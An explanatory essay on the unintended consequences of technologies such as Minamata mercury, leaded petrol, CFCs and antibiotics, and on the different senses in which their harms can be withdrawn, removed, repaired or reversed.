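# Unintended consequences of powerful technologies and whether they can be reversed

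## What is an unintended consequence, and what would reversing one mean?

An unintended consequence is an effect that an action was not meant to have, whether or not anyone foresaw it and whether it was good or harmful. New technologies have had many. Oil companies put lead in petrol to stop engines knocking, and the lead spread through city air. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as safe fluids for refrigerators, and the gases thinned the ozone layer. People have stopped some such harms and repaired a few. Others continue, and some cannot be undone. Historians, economists, engineers and sociologists have long argued about which harms belong in each group and why, and the debate now includes artificial intelligence.

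Writers often use "unintended" as if it meant "unforeseen", which confuses the question of blame. They also use "reversible" in several senses, so one person can call a problem solved because a ban is in force while another calls the same problem permanent because the soil is still poisoned.

### Why foresight fails

The American sociologist Robert Merton began the modern study of unintended consequences in 1936 with a paper called "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He wrote that the consequences of an action are, strictly speaking, only those things that would not have happened without it. An unanticipated consequence is one that the people who acted did not foresee. Merton added that such consequences need not be bad.

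He gave five reasons why people fail to foresee consequences. The simplest is ignorance. In the 1950s, the medical consensus was that methylmercury, which had contaminated fish in the Japanese town of Minamata, could not cross the placenta. As a result, experts at first missed the children it had poisoned before birth, according to the European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease*.

Another cause is error, which includes misjudging a situation and repeating what worked last time even though conditions have changed. A gardener who waters a cactus on the schedule that suited her tomatoes will kill it.

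Merton called his third reason the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that people want the first result so much that they do not consider what follows from it. *Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock, 2020) describes a man who is enthusiastic about a citywide traffic system that would clear the road for ambulances but has little interest in how long the patients will wait at the hospital.

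Basic values can have the same effect, because someone who acts out of duty may not ask where the act leads. Merton took his example from the German sociologist Max Weber. Devout Protestants worked hard and lived frugally because their faith required it, but this made them rich, and wealth gradually weakened their frugality.

Finally, a prediction can change what it predicts, because people may act on it once it is published. Karl Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow poorer. Merton thought that the spread of this prediction had helped trade unions to grow and so slowed the process Marx had described.

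These reasons do not excuse people equally. Someone who lacked knowledge that nobody had is easier to excuse than someone who could have found out but was too eager to ask.

Merton also gave two warnings about method that still apply. One is that it is hard to show that an action caused an effect. Many things that happen after a new technology arrives would have happened anyway.

Research on the vaccine against shingles, a painful rash caused by a herpes virus, shows how much work it can take to establish that a technology caused an effect. Researchers had noticed that vaccinated people developed less dementia. But people who get vaccinated differ from those who don't in motivation and knowledge about health, and those differences could explain the gap. Eyting, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia*, avoided this problem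 by using an age cutoff in Wales. When the vaccination programme there began on 1 September 2013, people born on or after 2 September 1933 were eligible for at least a year, while people born earlier were never eligible. Being born one week later raised the share who ever received the vaccine from 0.01% to 47.2%, and there is little reason to think that people born a week apart differ in any other way that matters.

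Over seven years, receiving the vaccine lowered the chance of a new dementia diagnosis by 3.5 percentage points, or about a fifth. The margin of error is wide (0.6 to 7.1 points), but the team found a similar effect in death certificates across England and Wales. In a follow-up, *The effect of shingles vaccination at different stages of the dementia disease*, the same group reports fewer diagnoses of mild cognitive impairment, and fewer deaths from dementia among people who already had it. The vaccine's clinical trials had never measured dementia. The benefit was both unintended and unanticipated, and it came to light only because an administrator had picked a birthday as the cut-off. Most technologies spread without a cut-off that separates users from non-users.

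Merton also warned that people revise their account of their purpose after the event. His example is a rider who was thrown from his horse and declared that he was simply dismounting. Companies and governments can do the same and have more to gain from it.

### Harm that somebody foresaw

In later work, Merton used "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms, and most social scientists followed him. In 2015 the political scientist Frank de Zwart argued that this habit had hidden a whole class of effects. An effect that nobody foresaw cannot have been intended, but people may well foresee effects they do not intend. Doctors who prescribe a drug, for example, do not want its side effects, but they know about them and judge the cure to be worth it.

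One of de Zwart's examples is China's one-child policy, which the government introduced to slow population growth. Many couples wanted a son, and by 2010, 118 boys were born for every 100 girls. The government didn't intend the shortage of girls, and scholars usually describe it as an unintended consequence. But research that de Zwart cites found that officials had anticipated the shortage, gone ahead with the policy, and stopped scholars from studying the problem. He calls such effects "permitted outcomes". Explaining them requires asking why people who foresaw the harm chose to proceed.

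*The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology*, an essay from Santa Clara University, divides anticipated unwanted effects into the probable and the improbable. The improbable ones are easy to overlook afterwards. Someone may have identified a danger before a product went on sale, and everyone else may have judged it, perhaps reasonably, too unlikely to act on.

De Zwart argues that the confusion has lasted because it suits everyone. Scholars get to discover things that officials supposedly missed, and officials would rather look ignorant than callous. Parvin and Pollock extend the argument to people who design technology, using a scene they built from several of their own conversations. When the traffic enthusiast hears about mass surveillance, hacking and the waste from millions of sensors, he replies that there are always unintended consequences. This admits the problem but leaves it for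 someone else to deal with, and it ends the discussion. Because the scene is a composite, it is good evidence of how the excuse works but not of how often people use it. De Zwart also concedes that whether officials foresaw a given harm has to be checked case by case.

At Minamata, the same harm was at different times unforeseen, accepted and concealed, and the record is unusually full. The chemical company Chisso used mercury as a catalyst to make acetaldehyde, an ingredient for plastics, and released waste water containing methylmercury into the bay. One of the company's researchers had shown by 1951 that the process produced organic mercury, but it is unclear whether anyone at the factory then knew that this was dangerous.

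That uncertainty ended in November 1956, when doctors at Kumamoto University concluded that people were falling ill from eating contaminated fish and named the factory's waste as the likely source. The prefecture asked the national health ministry whether the food safety law allowed it to stop the sale of fish from the bay. In 1957 the ministry replied that it did not, because there was no clear evidence that all the fish were poisonous. Meanwhile, trade ministry officials pressed their colleagues never to stop the factory, for the sake of economic growth. Nobody in either ministry wanted people to fall ill, but officials in both knew enough to expect it and let it continue.

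In October 1959 Hajime Hosokawa, the director of Chisso's hospital, finished an experiment on cat number 400. He had given it waste water from the acetaldehyde process every day for 78 days, and it developed the disease. Chisso kept the result secret and prohibited further studies. That December it installed a treatment system that, according to the European Environment Agency, did nothing to remove methylmercury and was only for show. The company also gave university researchers a fake sample. It kept using the process until 1968. Anyone who took the treatment system's stated purpose at face value would have made the mistake that Merton described.

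Lawyers have a more exact vocabulary for blame than sociologists do. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for criminal law in the US states, a person can cause a harm in four ways:

- purposely, if the harm is their conscious object;
- knowingly, if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow;
- recklessly, if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it;
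- negligently, if they should have been aware of such a risk and were not.

People who say "We did not intend it" deny only that they caused the harm on purpose. An unintended harm can still be a crime if the people responsible knew it would happen, knowingly ran the risk, or failed to notice a risk that any reasonable person would have noticed. Knowingly running a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient knowingly runs a grave risk and is right to do so. Accepting a foreseen harm can therefore be the better choice, but whoever accepts it owes a reason to the people who will bear it.

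Prevention also depends on the kind of harm. Where nobody foresaw the harm, more testing and monitoring are the obvious remedy. They would have helped little in Minamata after 1956. Another Japanese prefecture, Shizuoka, had used the same food safety law against poisonous shellfish in 1950, with evidence no stronger and the poison still unidentified. Minamata's fishing families lacked power over the decision whether to act. Where a company conceals harm, outsiders need access to its tests, and employees who find something need a safe way to publish it. Hosokawa resigned in 1962 without having made his results public. He testified about cat 400 from a hospital bed in 1970 and died later that year.

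### Four senses of reversal

"Irreversible" is as ambiguous as "unintended". In *Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2010) observes that any loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs one way. He distinguishes two more useful meanings. People may mean that a step closes off choices that would be better kept open until more is known. Economists call the value of keeping them open option value. Or people may mean that the thing lost was unique and nothing could replace it.

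Scientists also use "reversible" and "irreversible" loosely. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) examined 91 articles that relied on one or both concepts and found that three-quarters never defined them. Some researchers called a change irreversible if it would last longer than some period that matters to people. Others meant that it could never be undone, as with the extinction of a species.

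With technologies there is a further ambiguity, about what exactly is supposed to go back to how it was. There are four candidates:

- **Withdrawal**: people stop making or using the technology.
- **Removal**: people take back what the technology released into the world, or it decays.
- **Repair**: someone makes good the damage already done to people or nature.
- **Uninvention**: people lose the ability to make the technology.

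Bergen, writing about the burial of nuclear waste, proposes two conditions for calling a technology reversible. A society must be able to stop developing and using it, and to undo its undesirable outcomes. The first condition is withdrawal, and the second covers both removal and repair. Uninvention goes further than these conditions require, since a society can give up a technology it still knows how to make.

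An invented example shows how much the four can differ. Suppose a company sells a garden spray that kills slugs, and after some years doctors and birdwatchers find that it also poisons thrushes and seeps into wells, damaging the kidneys of people who drink the water. The government bans it and gardeners obey, so withdrawal is complete. But if the chemical stays in the soil for centuries, the wells remain poisoned and the thrushes keep dying. Any chemist with a copy of the patent can also make more.

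If the spray instead broke down by autumn each year, nobody would need to remove it. Without a ban, though, gardeners would spray again each spring, and the patients from earlier years would still be ill. In another case, the spray stays on sale and in the soil, but doctors learn to cure the kidney damage and conservationists bring in thrushes from another region. They have repaired the harm done so far, but will have to keep repairing new harm.

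Uninvention can end a technology's production without ending its use. If the company never patented its process, and the last two chemists who could run it died without training anyone, nobody could make the spray again. But gardeners with ten years' supply in their sheds would keep using it, so the birds and wells would be no better off.

Bergen ranks four ways of undoing consequences, from best to worst. Remediation removes the source of the problem and lets the surrounding system recover by itself. In reconstruction, people remove the source and actively rebuild what was there. Containment leaves the source in place and shields people from it, as when the neighbours of a poisoned well are told to drink bottled water. Compensation, the last resort, pays the victims when even containment is impossible. Paying a man for a ruined kidney is better than not paying him, but it doesn't heal the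 kidney.

Chlordecone, an insecticide that causes cancer, is a real pesticide of this sort. Banana growers on the French Caribbean islands of Guadeloupe and Martinique used it until 1993. The journalist Poinssot reported that the French state had let them continue for three years after banning it on the mainland. Evidence of its toxicity dated from the 1960s, according to Environmental Health News' *Decades of pesticide use in the French Caribbean*, so the harm was hardly unforeseen. Chlordecone persists in soil and water for centuries, and more than thirty years after its withdrawal, an estimated 90% of the islands' people have traces of it in their blood. A scientist could call the contamination reversible over a long enough timescale, but nobody farming there today will live to see the end of it. Residents have changed what they eat and how they farm, which in Bergen's terms is containment.

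Repair has only just begun, and in its weakest form. In March 2025 an appeal court in Paris found the state at fault and widened the criteria for compensation. In June 2026 the French parliament passed a law recognising the state's share of responsibility for the damage to health, nature and livelihoods. But Kombila (2026) points out that the government was at the same time contesting the consequences of the 2025 ruling before the country's highest administrative court. Ten days after the law passed, judges in Paris upheld the dismissal of the criminal case, partly because proof was difficult to produce.

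## How did leaded petrol and CFCs do harm, and how much of it was undone?

Thomas Midgley, an American engineer at General Motors, invented both leaded petrol and the first CFC refrigerant. Each solved a problem and was on sale within about three years of its discovery. Governments have since forced both almost entirely off the market. The ozone layer, which CFCs damaged, is slowly recovering, but lead from petrol is still in the soil, and the people it harmed as children will have the damage for life.

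### Lead and the knocking engine

In a petrol engine, a spark lights a compressed mixture of fuel and air, and the flame should spread smoothly through it. If the mixture gets too hot, the part the flame has not yet reached ignites by itself. The driver hears a metallic knock, and the engine loses power and wears out faster. Knock also limited engine efficiency, because compressing the mixture more gets more work out of the same fuel but makes knock more likely.

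Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, tried one additive after another until, in December 1921, they found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead (TEL) stopped the knock. In the hot cylinder, TEL breaks down into fine particles of lead oxide, which interrupt the reactions that make fuel ignite by itself. The particles fouled the engine, so chemists added a bromine compound that carried the lead out through the exhaust and into the air.

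Midgley knew from his own experiments that ethanol also stopped knock. But ethanol had to make up a tenth or more of the fuel, whereas less than a teaspoon of TEL was enough for a gallon, and General Motors could patent TEL. In 1925 Midgley still said publicly that no other material would stop knock.

Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five men died after working with TEL at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey. More than thirty others fell ill, some with hallucinations and convulsions, and newspapers began to call the product "loony gas". Workers had already died at General Motors and Du Pont plants. Midgley, who had spent part of the previous year recovering from lead poisoning, met reporters, poured TEL over his hands, breathed the vapour and told them he could do this every day without harm.

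Several cities and states banned leaded petrol. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell TEL, suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General called a conference for 20 May 1925. The historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz reconstructed the debate in *A "Gift of God"?* (1985), whose title quotes an Ethyl executive's description of TEL at the conference. The industry argued that the deaths were a factory safety problem that better equipment would solve.

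Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, thought this missed the larger danger. She said a company could control conditions inside a factory, but nobody could control the lead that every car would scatter outside. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

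The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which had about seven months to investigate. It examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati, many of them drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. The committee warned that wider use over many years might cause slow poisoning that so short a study could not detect, and it asked for further research at public expense. The government left that research to the industry, and sales resumed.

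### Who measured the lead

For the next forty years, most research on the health effects of leaded petrol came from one laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Lead and car companies paid for it, and its director, Robert Kehoe, was also Ethyl's chief medical adviser. Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested, including people who lived far from traffic. He concluded that lead was a natural part of the human body, that the body excreted about as much as it took in, and that nobody came to harm below roughly 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. American health authorities now follow up any child above 3.5. Kehoe also insisted that critics should prove harm before anyone restricted the product, but they had little evidence because his laboratory did most of the research.

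Kehoe's argument was flawed because he had no uncontaminated comparison group. By the time he began measuring, people everywhere had been mining, smelting and cooking with lead for centuries.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, found this out by accident. In the early 1950s he was using lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the surrounding air kept contaminating his samples. He built an extremely clean laboratory and calculated an age of about 4.55 billion years. He later found much more lead in surface seawater than in deep water, which suggested that it had recently come from the air. In 1965 he argued that the level Kehoe called normal was merely typical, and about a hundred times what people would naturally carry. In 1969 Patterson and two colleagues reported that lead in Greenland's snow had risen more than 200-fold since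 about 800 BC, most steeply after 1940.

None of this showed that ordinary lead levels did any harm. To find out whether they did, the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman measured the lead in baby teeth, which keep a record of exposure long after the lead has left the blood. He and his colleagues collected teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. In 1979 they compared 58 children who had high lead levels with 100 who had low levels. None had symptoms of lead poisoning. The high-lead group scored about 4.5 points lower on IQ tests after adjustment for differences such as parents' education. Teachers who did not know the lead results also rated children as more distractible the more lead their teeth contained.

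One study of this kind cannot rule out that some unmeasured disadvantage caused both the lead exposure and the low scores. Critics with ties to the lead industry made this point, and in 1991 two of them accused Needleman of misconduct. Federal investigators later cleared him. A better answer to the objection came in 2005, when Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled records of 1,333 children whom research teams in four countries had followed from infancy. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and a rise from 10 to 20 with a further loss of only 1.9. The damage per microgram was greatest at the low levels Kehoe had considered harmless.

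### The end of leaded petrol

Unleaded petrol first reached American filling stations because lead ruins the catalyst in catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut smog-forming exhaust gases, and they chose to do it with these converters. General Motors had brought leaded petrol to market, but it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it now wanted leaded petrol gone. From 1974 larger filling stations had to offer unleaded fuel for the new cars.

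Evidence about health then sped up the removal of lead from petrol. In a national survey of thousands of Americans, average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in refiners' use of lead. The Environmental Protection Agency had been considering looser limits in 1982, but it tightened them instead, and from 1986 it allowed less than a tenth as much lead in petrol as it had two years earlier. Among American children aged one to five, average blood lead fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 0.8 in 2011 to 2016. Manufacturers also stopped using lead in house paint and food cans during this time, so petrol does not account for the whole fall.

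Poorer countries went on selling leaded petrol for much longer. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale in Ohio. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated how many IQ points Americans alive in 2015 had lost to childhood lead exposure in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022). For children from the late 1970s onwards, they used blood measurements from national surveys. There were no such surveys earlier, so they estimated blood lead levels back to 1940 from the amount of leaded petrol that Americans burned. They then applied published estimates of the IQ points lost at each level and added up the losses.

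The total was 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970, when petrol use was high and there were few rules, lost an average of 5.9 points each. The figures for older people depend on extrapolation, and the IQ estimates come from observational studies, so the total is much less exact than it looks. A loss of two or three points is too small to notice in a single child, which helps explain why the harm went on for so long.

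Doctors have tried to repair the damage lead does to children. Walter Rogan and colleagues ran a trial, published in 2001, with 780 toddlers whose blood lead was between 20 and 44 micrograms per decilitre. Half received succimer, a drug that binds lead so the body can excrete it, and half received a placebo. The drug lowered the lead in their blood, but three years after treatment began, the treated children did no better than the others on tests of thinking and behaviour.

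Leaded petrol has been withdrawn worldwide, but the lead it released remains because lead is an element and never breaks down. It stays in roadside soil until wind or traffic stirs it up, and chemical analysis suggests that up to 40% of the lead in London's air in the 2010s came from petrol burned before 2000. It also stays in people's bones for decades. In 2020 UNICEF and the charity Pure Earth estimated that one child in three worldwide, up to 800 million, still had at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, mostly from sources other than petrol, such as battery recycling, paint and cookware.

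### A gas chosen for its safety

Refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, all of them toxic, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1928 Kettering asked Midgley for a fluid that was neither poisonous nor flammable. Midgley and two colleagues quickly settled on dichlorodifluoromethane, now called CFC-12. He demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by filling his lungs with the gas and blowing out a candle. He had been wrong about the safety of leaded petrol, but he was right that breathing CFC-12 posed little danger. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans and foam.

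CFCs are safe indoors because their molecules react with almost nothing, but the same property leads to damage in the stratosphere. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*, the gases circulate near the ground for decades without breaking down, which gives them time to rise that high. No test on a refrigerator or a laboratory animal would have revealed the problem. Even James Lovelock, the British scientist who detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic in the early 1970s, wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard.

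Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases ended up. In *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974) they reasoned that nothing in the lower atmosphere would destroy them. High in the stratosphere, however, strong ultraviolet light would break off chlorine atoms, and each atom would set off a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

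ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone in two steps. First, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). The chlorine monoxide then gives its oxygen atom to a free oxygen atom, which forms more O₂ and releases the chlorine to attack another ozone molecule. Each round turns one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom, which might have formed more ozone, into ordinary oxygen. By a common estimate, a single chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before it drifts back down in some other compound. A gas that makes up less than a billionth of the air can therefore thin the layer that shields the planet from ultraviolet light.

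The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. Pressure for further restrictions then eased as chemists refined their models. Official American estimates of eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984, and Du Pont, the largest producer, stopped working on substitutes.

In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station was thinning sharply every spring. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, of which 100 would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground level, and they call an area with less than 220 units a "hole". According to NASA, the lowest value over Antarctica was 194 in 1979, 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

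Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs destroy ozone, but their warning understated how fast and how severe the damage could be, and no model had predicted a hole over Antarctica. The models had missed the role of ice. Most chlorine in the stratosphere sits in compounds that leave ozone alone. In the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, thin clouds of ice form, and reactions on their surfaces convert those compounds into forms that sunlight splits when it returns in spring. *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years* (Winn, 2026) recounts how the chemist Susan Solomon and other researchers travelled to Antarctica in 1986 and tied the ozone loss to CFCs.

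### Why governments could agree

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. At first it only required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a full phase-out, in 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for poorer ones.

People usually say the agreement was reached because a few companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes were feasible, and the ozone hole was evidence that everyone could see. Du Pont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply, so diplomats needed the consent of only a few firms. Those firms could expect to sell the replacements, which cost more and would be hard for smaller rivals to make.

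The comparison with lead suggests that substitutes mattered more than the number of producers. Only a handful of companies ever made TEL, but that did not help to end its use, because Ethyl had nothing comparable to sell instead and the industry controlled the research for forty years. Being few in number gave the companies power, which they used to protect whichever product they expected to make money from. Leaded petrol began to decline in the United States only when car makers stopped needing it.

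The hole's own role is less clear. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later wrote that the negotiators had set the Antarctic findings aside because scientists could not yet explain them. On his account, governments acted on the 1974 theory before anyone had proved damage. But satellite images of the hole had alarmed the public during the talks, whereas there was never a comparable image of the harm from lead. Proof that CFCs had caused the hole also helped turn a 50% cut into a ban.

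The treaty also gave countries reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund paid for poorer countries to switch away from them. The fund is still running, and in November 2026 members agreed on a budget of $695 million for the next three years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty.

### The ozone layer in 2026

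Members have phased out 99.5% of the substances the treaty set out to eliminate. Since about 2000, ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by roughly a third relative to the level before the hole appeared. The decline is slow because CFCs last for decades to centuries and still leak from old insulation and landfills (IT-Online, *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992*, 2025).

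The ozone hole follows the trend only loosely. In 2025 it averaged 18.7 million square kilometres during the peak season, the fifth smallest since 1992. The amount of missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tonnes that year, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010, according to WMO (2026), the United Nations' weather agency. In 2026 the hole averaged about 25 million square kilometres, the seventh largest in 48 years of records.

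The weather made the 2026 ozone hole unusually large. A ring of strong winds called the polar vortex encloses the cold air in which the destructive clouds form. In August and September 2026 the large-scale waves that normally disturb the vortex were unusually weak, so it stayed big and cold for longer. Even so, the hole was not as deep as other large ones. Comparing the hole with how large it would have been at past chemical levels is a better guide to recovery than any single year's ranking. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, said that the hole could have been one to two million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if the chemicals had still been at their peak of 2000, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

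Forecasts for the ozone layer's full recovery vary. A 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). NASA now puts the Antarctic date in the 2070s. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report should follow at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

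The ozone layer can rebuild itself once the chlorine has gone, because sunlight constantly makes new ozone from ordinary oxygen. In Bergen's terms this is remediation, the best of the four ways of undoing a consequence. It doesn't help people who have already had skin cancer or cataracts because of the extra ultraviolet light.

### The trouble with the replacements

Manufacturers replaced CFCs first with HCFCs, which harm ozone less, and then increasingly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of the HFC most common in car air conditioners warms the planet about 1,400 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. The CFC it replaced causes several times more warming, so the switch itself helped the climate. But the number of air conditioners kept rising, and by 2016 HFC use was growing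 by 10% to 15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Governments foresaw this side effect. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, had listed HFCs among the gases to limit. Governments accepted this harm to stop a more urgent one, which is close to what de Zwart calls a permitted outcome, though here they had a good reason.

In October 2016, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to extend the treaty to HFCs, cutting their production and use by 80% to 85% in stages by 2047. So far 175 of the 198 members have ratified the amendment. World output of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Secretariat projects that annual emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050 without the amendment. If countries keep to the schedule, the world should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

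Some may not be doing so. HFC-23, a by-product of making other refrigerants, is among the strongest greenhouse gases that the treaty covers, and the air contains more of it than countries' reports account for. At their meeting in November 2026, members encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis.

Another gap is in the original treaty, whose limits do not apply to ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for making something else. The exemption seemed harmless in the 1990s because industry estimated that only 0.5% of the feedstock escaped, and experts expected its use to decline. The estimate was plausible, since a company that let its raw material leak would, as the atmospheric scientist Luke Western put it, "essentially be leaking their profits".

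Both assumptions were wrong. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, estimate that leakage is typically 3.6% of production. The use of these feedstocks also grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. One clue came from emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that was once the main raw material for CFCs. After 2010, when the ban on its other uses was complete, air measurements showed that tens of thousands of tonnes were still escaping every year, much more than old landfills and a 0.5% leak could explain.

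Part of the growth comes from the effort to fix the problem with HFCs. Manufacturers use carbon tetrachloride to make hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), the short-lived gases now replacing HFCs. Other feedstocks go into non-stick plastics and electric car batteries.

Reimann and colleagues projected levels of ozone-depleting chemicals to 2100 to estimate the effect of the leaks. If factories had cut leakage to 0.5% from 2024, chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere outside the polar regions would return to their 1980 level in 2066. At present leakage rates, they would return to it in 2073, a delay of seven years (range six to eleven). These dates are later than the 2040 given in the 2022 assessment because they refer to levels of the chemicals rather than of ozone. The team assumed that growth in most feedstocks would stop by 2034. If it continued at the recent pace until 2050, the delay would be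 well over ten years.

This could delay by years a recovery that takes most of a century, though better-run factories could avoid much of the delay. Scientists found the problem because they measure the air directly and do not have to rely on company reports. The same kind of monitoring had exposed cheating in 2018, when Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, banned worldwide since 2010, were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted against illegal producers. Leaded petrol had no such independent check until Patterson built his laboratory, about thirty years after the fuel first went on sale.

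Chemists still know how to make TEL and CFCs, so nobody has uninvented either. The two cases compare as follows on the other three senses of reversal.

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs and related gases |
|---|---|---|
| **Withdrawal** | Almost complete. No country has sold it for road vehicles since July 2021, but many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel. | Almost complete. Members of the treaty have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, but feedstock use is exempt and growing. |
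| **Removal** | Poor. Blood levels fell quickly, but lead does not decay and remains in soil and bones. | Under way but slow. The gases break down over decades to centuries, while old foam and landfills release more. |
| **Repair** | None for lost IQ. The drug that lowered children's blood lead did not improve their test scores. | Partial. The ozone layer is rebuilding itself and should recover between about 2040 and the 2070s, depending on the region. Past skin cancers and cataracts remain. |

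## Why have antibiotic resistance, carbon dioxide and PFAS proved so hard to reverse?

Governments ended most use of leaded petrol and CFCs by banning them, and users could switch to substitutes. Antibiotic resistance, carbon dioxide and PFAS (a large family of industrial chemicals that repel water and grease) have kept causing harm long after scientists understood the danger, each for a different reason. Resistant bacteria reproduce. Carbon dioxide stays in the air in enormous amounts, and the fuels that produce it supply most of the world's energy. PFAS have spread so thinly through water and soil that collecting them costs far more than making them did.

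### Antibiotics: a harm that evolves

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin in 1928, warned about resistance before most patients had taken the drug. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), he explained that microbes easily become resistant in the laboratory when exposed to doses too small to kill them. He imagined a Mr X who buys penicillin for a sore throat, takes too little and infects his wife with the surviving streptococci. She develops pneumonia, penicillin fails and she dies. Fleming advised anyone who uses penicillin to use enough.

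Fleming was right about the danger, but a full dose does not remove it. In a large population, a few bacteria may already carry a mutation or gene that protects them. The antibiotic kills their competitors, and they multiply. Resistance spreads through this selection, not because a weak dose teaches bacteria to resist, as his story implied. The same selection happens among harmless bacteria in the gut, which can pass resistance genes to dangerous ones on plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy to each other.

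By 1948, the bacteriologist Mary Barber had found that more than half of the staphylococcal infections at one London hospital resisted penicillin. The streptococci that cause strep throat are an exception, and doctors still treat them with penicillin.

Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimate that 1.14 million fewer people would have died in 2021 if every resistant infection had been a treatable one instead, and 4.71 million fewer if those infections had not happened at all. The first number measures the harm of resistance itself. The team expects it to reach 1.91 million a year by 2050, for a total of about 39 million deaths from 2025 to 2050. The World Health Organization was still using that total in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns*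 (2026).

These figures are model estimates, even for countries without data, and they may be too low. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study that followed 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries and found that resistance caused a much larger share of deaths from severe hospital infections than such models had suggested.

### How fast resistance should fade

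If doctors stop using a drug, resistance to it should decline, because resistance usually has a price. A mutation that stops a drug from attaching to the cell's protein-making machinery, for instance, may also slow that machinery down. Biologists call this the fitness cost and write it as *s*. Hall, Angst and colleagues (2014), in *Costs of antibiotic resistance*, define it by what happens when resistant and sensitive bacteria live together without the drug. If the resistant ones leave only 1 − *s* descendants for every one that the sensitive ones leave, the ratio of resistant to sensitive bacteria after *t* generations is

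ratio after *t* generations = starting ratio × (1 − *s*)ᵗ

If resistant and susceptible bacteria start out equally common, the ratio of resistant to susceptible falls to 1:100 after *t* = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *s*) generations, where *s* is the fitness disadvantage of resistance. This is about 460 generations if *s* is 1% and about 46,000 if *s* is 0.01%. If the bacteria divided once a day, the first would take fifteen months and the second 126 years.

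Laboratories cannot easily tell these cases apart. *Persistence of antibiotic resistance in bacterial populations* (Andersson and Hughes, 2011) reports that the most sensitive competition experiments detect fitness disadvantages down to about 0.3%. Resistance with no detectable disadvantage could therefore fade within five years or outlast everyone now alive. The disadvantage also depends on the bacterium's surroundings. Hall and colleagues cite a mutation that was harmful in one drug-free growth medium and beneficial in another.

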